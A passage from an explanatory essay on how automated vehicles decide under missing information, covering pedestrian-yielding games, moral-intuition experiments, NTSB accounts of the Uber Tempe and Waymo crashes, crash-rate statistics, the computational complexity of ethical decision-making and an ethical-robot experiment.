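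Let d be the probability that the pedestrian is distracted, and suppose that attentive pedestrians wait. The expected loss is (1 − d) × 1 + d × 1,000 from continuing and (1 − d) × 2 + d × 1 from braking, so braking is better when d exceeds one in a thousand. That threshold is the loss from a delay divided by the loss from a collision, so it falls as designers give more weight to life relative to time.

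### The robot that never sets off

"Save the most lives" gives no weight to time. Under that rule, the vehicle should brake for any pedestrian who has any chance of stepping into the road, however long the delay, and on a busy street there is always such a pedestrian.

Engineers call a version of this the freezing robot problem, in which a robot that allows for every possible movement of the people around it finds no safe path and stops. On a street 7 metres wide with people on both pavements, someone walking at 1.5 metres per second can be 4.5 metres into the road within three seconds. Two people facing each other across the street can therefore together reach any point across its width, and a planner that excludes any space a person might occupy finds no path past them.

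Goodall drew a similar conclusion from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human. He noted that a car following this rule literally might not shift into gear, since leaving the driveway carries some risk of hurting someone. Geisslinger and colleagues conclude that driving at all means accepting some remaining risk of collision.

Weighing each movement by its probability solves part of the problem. The planner can then ignore a sudden dash that almost never happens, provided something else counts in favour of driving on. If only deaths count, the only reason to drive on is that standing still might also cause deaths. A stationary vehicle can block an ambulance or cause a crash behind it, and a taxi that never arrives may lead its customer to drive home drunk. A vehicle at a kerb can hardly estimate these deaths, so in practice designers have to give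 convenience some value or set a level of risk they will tolerate.

The planner can also allow for other people's reactions. Pedestrians on a crowded pavement make room for one another, and a robot that expects them to make room for it too will find gaps it would otherwise treat as blocked. But the robot then depends on their cooperation, and an inattentive pedestrian won't step aside.

### Will pedestrians take advantage?

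In the game above, an attentive pedestrian waits because the vehicle may keep going. If the vehicle instead brakes whenever d exceeds one in a thousand, and everyone knows this, an attentive pedestrian does best to cross. The pedestrian can also make the vehicle more likely to brake by staring at a phone.

The planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball made the best-known argument of this kind in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). He argued that pedestrians will be able to step out in front of automated vehicles with impunity because the vehicles will avoid risk. He thought this could make city neighbourhoods better for people on foot, but that slow progress through them could put people off using the vehicles.

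The argument relies on the vehicle being more reliable than human drivers. Pedestrians are cautious around human drivers partly because those drivers sometimes fail to see them. Given the values in the table, a pedestrian should wait if the chance that the driver has not seen them is greater than one in a thousand. Pedestrians no longer have that reason to wait if a vehicle almost never fails to see people.

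A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, so a pedestrian who steps out closer than that will be hit even if the software reacts instantly. Pedestrians may also be unsure whether a vehicle is automated or whether it has seen them. Many people let a car pass out of politeness or because the law requires it, reasons that the costs in the table leave out.

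Pedestrians who step in front of self-driving vehicles, expecting them to stop, would not obviously be doing anything wrong by the standard of saving lives. If the vehicles stop every time, nobody dies, and the pedestrians get where they are going sooner. The danger is that they carry the habit over to cars with human drivers, who may not stop.

Geisslinger and colleagues wrote in 2022 that such abuse "may be a future problem", and proposed giving less weight to the risks faced by the people responsible for it. This would deter pedestrians only if they knew about it and believed it.

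People have already exploited the caution of driverless vehicles in another way. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. They were protesting to get rid of the taxis, so this is weak evidence of what ordinary pedestrians in a hurry will do. Better evidence would compare how often the same people step out in front of automated and human-driven cars, after they have had months to learn the difference.

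### Does it matter why the bus driver swerved?

Many people think intent matters in itself, as well as being a clue to what will happen next. Suppose a man alone in a car tries to ram an automated vehicle. The vehicle can hit his car, which would kill him with probability 0.5, or swerve, which would kill a passer-by with probability 0.4. Nobody else is in danger. Swerving would lead to fewer expected deaths, but most people would probably say that the vehicle should hit the attacker's car.

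The philosopher Veljko Dubljević and colleagues developed the agent-deed-consequence model to explain such reactions. According to the model, people judge a situation by combining evaluations of three things: the person's character and intentions, whether the act is right or breaks a rule, and the outcome. "Save the most lives" considers only the outcome.

In *Deciphering moral intuition*, Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018) tested the model with stories unrelated to traffic. In their first experiment, 525 people recruited online read about a man whose doctor suspects that he has syphilis. The story had eight versions, which varied whether the man had been loyal to his wife or had cheated on her, whether he told her the truth about the doctor's suspicion or lied, and whether it was a false alarm or both of them were ill. Each participant rated all eight versions for moral acceptability from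 1 to 10. Loyalty raised the rating by 1.86 points, telling the truth by 4.44 and a good outcome by only 0.55.

Dubljević and colleagues suggested that the outcome may have counted for little in the story about marital honesty because the stakes were low, so the story may not tell us much about fatal crashes. Their second experiment, with 786 people, added a hijacked aeroplane whose passengers and pilot either die or survive, and the strength of the three effects changed. *Cooperative behavior in the workplace*, a later experiment on teamwork, again found the largest effect for the deed, but its stakes were also low.

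Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, carried out the first test of the model in traffic. They surveyed 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, each of whom rated one version of two everyday driving stories. In one story, a parent who is late for the school run comes to a yellow light. The parent is either caring or abusive and either stops or speeds up to beat the red. The child then either gets to school on time or misses school because of a minor crash. The average ratings, again from 1 to 10, were:

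| | Stops | Speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Caring parent | 7.77 | 4.59 |
| Abusive parent | 4.67 | 2.87 |

A caring parent who sped up and an abusive parent who stopped received nearly the same rating. The outcome also mattered, but more for good characters. Arriving on time instead of crashing raised the caring parent's rating from 5.09 to 7.17, but the abusive parent's only from 3.40 to 4.16. Participants who leaned towards utilitarian principles did not differ reliably from the rest in how they weighed character, deed and outcome.

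These results come from a single story. A second story, about a man driving his mother's cat to an animal hospital, explained only about 8% of the variation in ratings, and Pflanzer and colleagues left it out of their further tests. They also acknowledge that the drivers in their stories were human and that participants knew how each trip ended. Knowing the outcome may lead people to judge an unlucky driver more harshly than a lucky one who took the same risk.

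A larger problem with applying the experiments to the attacker in the car is that participants rated only how acceptable a driver's conduct was. Nobody asked them whether a vehicle may put that driver in greater danger because of it. A person can think very badly of the abusive parent and still believe that the parent has as much right as anyone to survive a crash. To derive a rule for vehicles from the ratings, a defender of the model needs a further premise, such as that people who deliberately endanger others lose part of their claim to protection. That premise is plausible for an attacker, but much less so for a parent who speeds up at a yellow light.

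Consequentialists have a reply to the case of the attacker as well. John Stuart Mill held that a motive affects the worth of the person who acts but not whether the act is right. On this view, the experiments confuse judgments about a person's worth with judgments about what to do, and only the second kind should guide a vehicle. Intent is still evidence of what might happen next, since an attacker who misses may turn round and try again, or ram somebody else. The swerve is therefore likely to lead to more than the 0.4 deaths in the example. And if vehicles always swerved away from attackers, attacks would become easier and perhaps more common.

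This reply covers most realistic cases, but not one where the attacker can do no more harm after the crash and nobody else will ever hear about it. A consequentialist who counts only lives must then say that the vehicle should endanger the passer-by. Some people will accept that, while others will take it as proof that the rule leaves something out, and knowing more about the road would not settle their disagreement.

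For a real vehicle, though, it may hardly matter who is right, because malice is so hard to detect from motion. Goodall describes a study from the early 2000s in which the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute fitted cars with sensors and recorded ordinary driving. In a flying pass, a driver approaches a stopped queue at high speed and changes abruptly into an empty turning lane. This safe manoeuvre often looked the same as a near crash in the sensor data. To tell them apart, the researchers had to watch video of the driver's face for signs of alarm, and they could take as long as they needed.

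The deed is the easiest part of the agent-deed-consequence model for a vehicle to observe. Its cameras can show that a car has run a red light or crossed a solid line. But people break traffic rules for good reasons as well as bad ones. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts about an automated vehicle stuck behind a cyclist on a road with solid double lines. Their framework, based on the interviews, puts safety first and lets a vehicle break the law when strict compliance would defeat more important aims. If a well-designed vehicle may cross the line, then a human driver crossing it is poor evidence of bad character.

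Deliberate attacks are also very rare, so even an accurate detector would usually be wrong when it flagged a driver as an attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100,000 vehicles that swerve into oncoming traffic does so on purpose. Software that recognises 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would, out of 100,000 such vehicles, flag about 1,000 innocent drivers and, almost certainly, the one attacker. If an automated vehicle gave less weight to the lives of the people it flagged, nearly all of them would be people who had fainted, looked at a phone or swerved to avoid a child.

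## What have vehicles on public roads done when they lacked information?

In Goodall's bridge example, the vehicle recognises that a bus is coming towards it. But in March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, tracked a woman for 5.6 seconds without ever classifying her as a pedestrian, then hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The vehicle was not yet automated in the full sense, because Uber was still developing the software and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. But the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained Uber's data and published what the software had inferred at each moment.

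### Five seconds in Tempe

The woman was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence, during most of which the vehicle was travelling at 44 or 45 mph:

| Seconds before impact | The software's classification | Its predicted path for her |
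|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the test vehicle's lane |
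| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's lane |

The software predicted an object's movement partly from its classification. It predicted that a car or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it also used the object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the classification changed. The software measured the woman's position repeatedly, but each time it reclassified her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. It could predict that someone would cross the road outside a crosswalk only if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian.

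The vehicle had time to stop. It was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision. At that speed, it could have stopped in about 42 metres, even though Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly the braking could build up.

With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the software planned to steer around an object it had classified as stationary. By 1.2 seconds, it had reclassified the object as a bicycle in the car's lane, and the steering plan no longer worked. The software then suppressed braking for a full second, until 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it expected the operator to take over in a real emergency.

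Uber had also designed the software to brake hard after the pause only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though hard braking would have made the crash less severe. If the maximum permitted braking had taken full effect 1.2 seconds before impact, the vehicle would have hit the woman at about 18 mph.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was that the operator was looking at her phone instead of the road. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing causes. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and braked hard even when this could only make a collision less severe.

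### A child between two cars

Nearly eight years later, on the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the vehicle had dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into the next street with nobody aboard. Five cars were queuing in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the fifth car and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo vehicle was travelling at 17 mph. It braked and hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

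Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the vehicle detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and had slowed to under 6 mph by the time it hit her. If that is right, any failure of the software was very different from that of Uber's, because it recognised her promptly once she came into view, but the SUV hid her until she was almost in front of the vehicle.

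However, a driver can allow for a child who is still out of sight, and there were plenty of reasons to do so on this street. According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), other children were in the area and a crossing guard was on duty, although police said the girl had crossed away from the guard and outside the crosswalk. Five days after the crash, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the vehicle "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time (*ODI Resume*, 2026).

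The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, so 17 mph was legal there. But a 15 mph zone ended about 12 metres before that point, a distance the vehicle would cover in 1.6 seconds. NHTSA plans to examine how the software behaves in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to posted limits. The NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its March account. In November, Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news report, described NHTSA's investigation as still under way.

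### Would a human driver have hit her harder?

Waymo also claimed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. It attributed this figure to "our peer-reviewed model" but did not name the model or publish the calculation. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that the company used the older of its two models of human drivers. That model is almost certainly NIEON, which represents a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict.

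The NIEON model assumes that the simulated human did whatever the automated vehicle did before the conflict began, including driving at the same speed, and then estimates when an attentive person would react. The comparison therefore takes the 17 mph as given and can't show whether a careful human would have been driving more slowly past a school at drop-off time, which is the question NHTSA is asking. NIEON is still a demanding standard in one respect, because no real driver is always attentive.

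The starting speed could matter as much as the reaction time. Suppose both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared, the human starts braking 0.8 seconds after the girl appears, and the point of impact stays the same. Waymo's two figures then imply that its vehicle started braking about 0.3 seconds sooner than the human would have. If the human had been driving at 15 mph instead of 17, they would have hit her at 9 mph instead of 14. At 12 mph, they would have stopped about a metre short of her.

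In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, the Reference Driver, developed with Delft University of Technology. It can simulate a driver who anticipates a risk and acts before any conflict arises, so it could in principle address NHTSA's question. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, but an outside team would also need detailed recordings from the vehicle. No independent check of the 14 mph figure appears to have been published. Peer review of the general model does not verify this result, which also depends on the measurements Waymo entered.

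### A wrong answer about a school bus

Eleven days before the Santa Monica crash, another Waymo vehicle lacked a much simpler fact. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings. A school bus in Austin, Texas, had stopped with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended, which legally required other traffic to wait. The Waymo vehicle stopped and sent a query to a human remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the vehicle drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

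Up to that point, the vehicle had handled incomplete information sensibly by stopping and requesting the missing fact from someone who might know it. But the answer was wrong, and the vehicle acted on it while the stop arms were still out.

Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses in December 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the company said it had fully deployed the fix by 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin incident. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had worked, and said that most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix. According to Albeu, an Austin school district memo describes a vehicle passing a bus in late 2025 while a pupil was still in the road.

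Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing. Passing a bus without hitting anyone may be no worse than waiting, judged by its outcome, but it looks much worse in terms of expected harm because a child may step out from in front of the bus. Crash statistics don't include cases where nobody was hit.

Albeu reports that Waymo issued another recall in June 2026 because its software let vehicles enter areas closed for roadworks. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways after similar incidents.

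### Do driverless vehicles injure fewer people?

Individual cases can't show how often vehicles fail, and the wider record is much more favourable, at least for Waymo. According to Jang, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless vehicles had crashes serious enough to report to the police at a 68% lower rate than human drivers in the same areas and years.

Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the cities where it operates, and compares its own crashes with that estimate. It reports that its vehicles had 81% fewer crashes with injuries, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse over about 127 million driverless miles.

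The 90% reduction is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports it as 27 fewer crashes, which implies about three where the human benchmark predicts thirty. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 70% to 98%. The figure for all injury crashes is more certain, since it implies nearly a hundred crashes where the benchmark predicts about five hundred.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, which probably makes its driving look worse than it is. Such a count would include the death of a man in Dallas in August 2026. According to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), a car hit the man, who then struck a Waymo vehicle in the opposite lane.

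Jang's analysis of federal crash reports also suggests that other drivers cause many of these crashes. In the more serious rear-end collisions, automated vehicles were hit about eight times as often as they hit someone else. For human drivers, the two are equally common.

*Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 322 crashes in California up to January 2024 and likewise found the most damage at the rear. It traced crashes at intersections mainly to habitual rule-breaking and to expectations about how others would behave, so bad predictions of intent contribute to crashes.

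Several biases affect these comparisons:

- Operators must report even trivial contacts, whereas human drivers rarely report theirs. In 43% of the collisions that Waymo reported and could analyse this way, the change of velocity was below 1 mph, and the company acknowledges that there is no reliable human benchmark for such crashes. The result therefore depends on which crashes researchers decide are serious enough to count.
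- A tow truck is a poor sign of a serious crash. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed towing, against 159 in which the other party's did. Operators often recover a vehicle because it cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.
- An empty vehicle has nobody inside to injure. In Jang's data, 65.6% of the human crashes injured someone, compared with 28.1% of the driverless ones, and leaving out empty vehicles closes about 42% of that gap.
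- Operators write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to code them, and it identified the automated vehicle as the one that struck the other in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it had.

These biases could change the size of Waymo's advantage, but they probably don't explain all of it. The 68% figure comes from researchers outside the company. It covers crashes as well as injuries, so empty seats cannot explain most of it.

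Other operators are harder to judge because few publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), a Vietnamese news report on US crash filings, lists eight crashes involving Tesla's Cybercab in the two months after it began carrying the public in Austin. Four were minor crashes of driverless cars. The other four involved test cars with a supervising driver, and Tesla withheld its descriptions of those crashes as confidential business information.

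### Did any vehicle weigh one group of lives against another?

None of the accounts of these cases describes a vehicle calculating which action would save the most lives. In Tempe, the NTSB's table records classifications, predicted paths and planned manoeuvres, but no estimate of how many people might die. In Santa Monica, the vehicle was empty and the girl was the only person known to be in danger. In Austin, the question was whether a bus had its signals on.

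A vehicle that followed "save the most lives" perfectly would have had little to calculate in any of these cases. It would have braked for the woman in Tempe as soon as it recognised that she was crossing, braked for the girl, and waited behind the bus. It needed more basic facts than the number of people on a bus. Two fatal crashes of Ford cars in 2024 fit the same pattern, although human drivers were responsible for those cars. The NTSB (2026) found that the cars' hands-free driving system had failed to stop for stationary vehicles and that the drivers had relied on it too much.

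Still, three incidents are weak evidence about what vehicles do in general. Finding no such choice in a random sample of three would be compatible with a rate as high as 63% among all cases. These three were also not selected at random, because investigators pick events that injured someone or broke an important law. If a vehicle avoided a pedestrian by scraping an empty parked car, it would have made the kind of choice philosophers discuss, but the records would probably list it as a minor collision.

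Investigators also had no particular reason to look for such choices, because the NTSB looks for the causes of an accident and NHTSA looks for safety defects. The absence of a comparison from their reports does not prove that none took place.

It would be harder to find one in current software in any case. Uber's software gave each object a label and a predicted path, which investigators could read afterwards. Driving software that learns from data may have acquired a preference for one kind of collision over another in training, without ever estimating the number of deaths. To detect such a preference, someone would have to rerun the software on the same scene with different people in it, such as three pedestrians on the left instead of one, and see whether it steered differently. Waymo could run this experiment in its own simulator, but outsiders would need access to the software.

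## Would more computing power, better sensors or shared data supply what is missing?

The remedy depends on what kind of information is missing. Better sensors would probably not have saved the woman in Tempe, because Uber's software measured her position repeatedly but misinterpreted the measurements. In Santa Monica, data from another vehicle might have helped, because the car the girl had just left was well placed to detect her.

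Better sensors and shared data can supply facts that the vehicle cannot currently detect, such as the number of people on a bus. When the vehicle has the facts but too little time to work out what would follow from each action, a faster computer can work through more of the consequences. None of these can supply facts that do not exist yet, such as whether the bus driver will steer back when the driver has not decided.

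### How fast the possibilities multiply

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines how much computation different moral theories require. It uses complexity theory, which studies how the number of steps a computer needs grows with the size of a problem. A faster computer completes each step sooner but doesn't reduce the number of steps.

A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists usually call these problems tractable. NP contains problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, although finding one may take far longer. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, but most computer scientists believe they do, and Stenseke assumes so.

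| Difficulty | Meaning | Example for an outcome-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| P | The steps grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size | Choosing the best single action when every outcome is known |
| NP-hard | At least as hard as every problem in NP | Finding exact probabilities in an arbitrary network of causes |
| PSPACE-complete | Among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a tractable amount of memory, however long it takes | Planning over a limited period when part of the world is hidden |
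| Undecidable | No program can solve every case, even with unlimited time | The same planning problem with no end date |

Stenseke starts with an agent that may perform only one of the actions available to it and has an "oracle", an imaginary device that instantly gives the moral value of any outcome. The agent checks each action once and keeps the best, so doubling the number of actions doubles the work. If each outcome has several values to add up, such as deaths and injuries, the problem is still easy, because the work is the number of actions times the number of values.

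The problem becomes difficult when the agent can combine actions. A car that brakes while steering may skid, so the value of doing both is not the sum of the values of doing each alone, and the agent has to query the oracle about every combination. A vehicle that can brake, steer right, sound its horn and flash its lights, each at most once, has 15 possible combinations, or 64 if the order matters. With ten actions, there are 1,023 combinations and 9,864,100 ordered plans. These numbers grow faster than any fixed power of the number of actions, so the problem is intractable even for an agent with a perfect oracle.

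A real vehicle can also repeat actions. If it chooses among five actions at each of ten steps, there are 5¹⁰ possible paths, or about 9.8 million. A computer that checked a billion paths a second would finish in a hundredth of a second. If one other road user can make any of three moves at each step, there are 15¹⁰ joint paths, or about 577 billion, and checking them would take the same computer almost ten minutes. With two such road users, it would take more than a year. A computer a thousand times faster would cut that to about nine and a half hours, but adding a third road user would more than cancel the improvement.

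A vehicle has to predict the outcomes of its possible actions. One method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Finding exact probabilities in such a network is NP-hard in general. Roff expected engineers to choose a kind of model for automated vehicles that allows for hidden facts. Planning with this kind of model is PSPACE-complete over a limited period and undecidable over an unlimited one.

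### What a worst-case result leaves open

Stenseke concludes from results like these that perfect moral machines are impossible. Given the usual assumptions, he is right if "perfect" means finding the best action in every conceivable situation. But his results describe the hardest cases of each problem, which a vehicle may never encounter. The bridge example, for example, had three options and took a few lines of arithmetic.

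Many problems also have a structure that a program can exploit. If only the number of times the vehicle takes each action matters, and not the order, the 9.8 million paths lead to 1,001 different results. Stenseke notes that a program can find exact probabilities in polynomial time in a Bayesian network where each event depends only on the one before it. Events in traffic have more complicated dependencies, but a cyclist two streets away usually has no effect on the next three seconds.

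A vehicle can also use an approximate answer. Suppose its software can simulate the bus driver's behaviour and must estimate q, the probability that the bus corrects in time. Simulating 10,000 randomly chosen futures would usually give q to within about one percentage point, whether the model contains a million possible futures or a trillion. On the bridge, that would be accurate enough unless q were very close to the threshold between two options.

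Stenseke reports that approximating the probabilities in an arbitrary Bayesian network is NP-hard too. One approximation method is fast if the network contains no probabilities close to zero, but accidents involve many such probabilities. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, 10,000 random simulations will almost always miss it, even if it would kill forty people.

Some planning problems are hard even to approximate. Stenseke's example is a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where any unwatched child may get into mischief. In the general form of this problem, finding the best plan is PSPACE-hard, and so is deciding whether that plan achieves anything at all. A vehicle that must choose which of many road users to track closely faces a similar problem, but only for a few seconds at a time.

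More computing power would therefore bring modest benefits. On a computer twice as fast, forecasting software such as *Mode-as-Sequence* could produce six paths in less time than it now takes to produce three. That would reduce the number of missed movements, but it would not correct a bad model of the bus driver. If the model implies that q is 0.45 when the true figure is 0.2, even a billion simulations will give an estimate very close to 0.45.

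Stenseke himself says that a complexity analysis reveals little about an automated car's moral competence unless it accounts for that car's particular capacities. His results are a good reason to distrust any claim that a machine has found the best possible action, but they do not rule out its finding a good one.

### Could the calculation run for ever?

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, makes a more sweeping argument, based on a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936. The halting problem is to predict whether a program will finish or run for ever on a given input. Turing showed that no single program can do this correctly for every program and every input.

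Passamonti imagines a military drone that has learned its moral principles from data. It must destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. The drone has approved a strike on an air base when civilians gather beside the target. It has to decide again, and if its calculation never finishes, it will carry out the strike it approved earlier. Passamonti then imagines a second machine that checks in advance whether the drone will always reach a decision. He argues that no such machine can exist, by Turing's theorem. He thinks a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances, so he concludes that the drone is not one.

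The argument has a gap, because Turing's theorem rules out only a single checker that can determine whether every program finishes. Engineers can still prove that a particular program finishes, and they can write programs so that the proof is easy. The simplest way is to set a time limit, for example 100 milliseconds, after which the software stops calculating and takes the best action it has found so far.

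Passamonti says that his conclusion holds for any machine that learns its principles from data, including neural networks, because people cannot understand what such a machine has learned. But an ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers performs the same number of operations on every input, whatever it has learned, so it always produces an answer, even if that answer is terrible or impossible to explain. Passamonti concedes that many of the drone's decisions may be computable, and claims only that nobody can know beforehand which. If the program has a time limit, however, people can know beforehand that it will finish running for every decision.

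He also assumes that a human operator would always reach a decision. People sometimes freeze in emergencies, and few would say this stops them from being moral agents.

The drone does illustrate the practical problem of what a machine should do when time runs out. Passamonti's drone is dangerous because it continues the strike by default. If its designers had made it abort instead, the civilians would be safe when the calculation didn't finish. An automated vehicle also needs a good default, because a calculation that takes ten seconds is as useless to it as one that never ends.

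### The robot that saved neither

An experiment reported in *Towards an ethical robot* (2014) shows how a machine can fail even with good information and enough time to calculate. Winfield, Blum and Liu built a small wheeled robot with a "consequence engine", a simulator that predicts the results of the robot's possible actions and of the movements of others nearby. They placed it in an arena with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Other robots, standing in for humans, could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, and they drove straight towards it.

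The rescuing robot had advantages that no vehicle on a public road has. An overhead tracking system supplied the positions of all the robots, and the researchers had programmed in the location of the hole. Every half second, the engine could simulate about 30 actions, each ten seconds into the future. It scored the danger of each action to everyone. In Winfield and colleagues' example, 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole. If the "human" was equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot took an action safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the action least dangerous to the "human", even at some risk to itself.

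When there was one human to save, the robot succeeded every time. It drove into the other robot's path, so the other robot turned to avoid a collision and missed the hole.

The researchers then added a second human, at the same distance from the hole as the first. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, says there was clearly time to save one. If so, a robot that picked one at random and stuck with it should have saved at least 33 humans, compared with the 22 saved using the consequence engine.

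Videos showed the robot setting off towards one human, then turning towards the other and losing the time it needed to reach either. Winfield called this "dithering", though he later admitted that he had made the robot sound too human. The engine had no rule for choosing between equal dangers, and it repeated the comparison every half second without giving any weight to the rescue already under way. The robot sometimes succeeded, but only because small differences in the robots' starting positions and timing led it to favour one human early.

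The researchers deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. A faster computer would not have supplied one, and might have made the robot switch more often. Tossing a coin and sticking to the result would have worked better, and a reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Isaac Asimov had given his later fictional robots a random element to break such ties. Under "save the most lives", saving either human is better than saving neither, though the rule does not determine which one to save. The robot fell short of the rule because it compared actions one moment at a time instead of comparing whole plans, including the plan of repeatedly changing direction.

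Later work made the method easier to check and reduced the computation it needed. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) used the hole scenario again to verify the robot's choices. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), this involved replacing the numerical scores with logical comparisons of how bad each outcome was and who suffered it. The same paper describes a second version of the engine, for humanoid robots, that simulated only a sample of the possible actions. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), the engine becomes an "ethical layer" that can block or enforce an action chosen by the robot's ordinary controller.

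Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other team that had given a physical robot moral principles. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found 48 designs for ethical machines of all kinds, including software. In 2023, Stenseke wrote that the field still had no benchmark for comparing them, so a result such as 19 successful runs out of 33 applies only to the arena where it was measured.

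### What could other vehicles report?

A bus could count its passengers and broadcast the number by radio. The standard vehicle-to-vehicle safety message in the United States already gives a vehicle's position, speed, heading, braking and size about ten times a second, but it does not have to include the number of people inside. In Europe, the emergency system eCall can report how many seat belts are fastened, but it contacts the emergency services after a crash, too late for an oncoming car to use the information.

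On the invented numbers for the bridge, a message giving the bus's passenger count would save an average of 0.19 lives per crash of this kind. Suppose again that the bus is as likely to carry 1 person as 49. Without a count, the vehicle should hit the bus, which means 0.8 expected deaths. With a count, it should hit the bus if 1 person is aboard (0.32 expected deaths) and drive off the bridge if 49 are (0.9), for an average of 0.61.

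A message about the driver could be worth about as much. If the bus carries ten people and the driver is as likely to have fainted as to be distracted, the vehicle's best option gives 0.495 expected deaths. A camera in the cab could detect a faint. The vehicle would then hit the bus head-on if the driver had fainted (0.5 expected deaths) and squeeze past if he was only distracted (0.09), for an average of 0.295.

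Crashes like this are so rare that neither message would save many lives. Messages about ordinary hazards look more useful. A school bus could broadcast that its stop arms are out, so a vehicle like the one in Austin would not have to rely on a remote assistant's answer. A parked car could report that a rear door has just opened, and a car with a clear view of a child could send her position to one whose view is blocked.

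How much shared data helps depends on how many vehicles have the equipment to send and receive it. In 2017 the US road safety agency proposed making this equipment compulsory in new cars, but it later withdrew the proposal. Volkswagen began fitting it to the Golf in Europe in 2019. If a third of vehicles had it, two vehicles that met by chance could communicate only one time in nine. Most pedestrians and cyclists would still carry no transmitter, although a vehicle that detected them could report them to others.

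Occupancy messages would also give drivers a reason to lie. If vehicles avoid hitting the car with more people in it, a driver who is alone benefits from reporting four passengers. A digital signature can prove which vehicle sent a message but not whether its seats are full, and anyone can fasten a belt across an empty seat.

However, people have more reason to lie about an empty car than about an occupied one. The owner of an empty taxi might claim that it is occupied to protect it from damage, but nobody inside a car wants other vehicles to treat it as empty. A signed "nobody aboard" message is therefore more believable than a "four aboard" message. It is also useful, because about half of the driverless vehicles in Jang's crash data were empty.

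A driverless taxi that reports only that it is empty would also raise fewer privacy concerns, because it has no passenger to expose. A car that continuously broadcasts how many people it carries lets anyone with a receiver find out when a particular driver is alone. Changing the car's identifier often makes it harder to follow, but someone watching the road can still match a message to the car in front of them.

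### Decisions nobody has made yet

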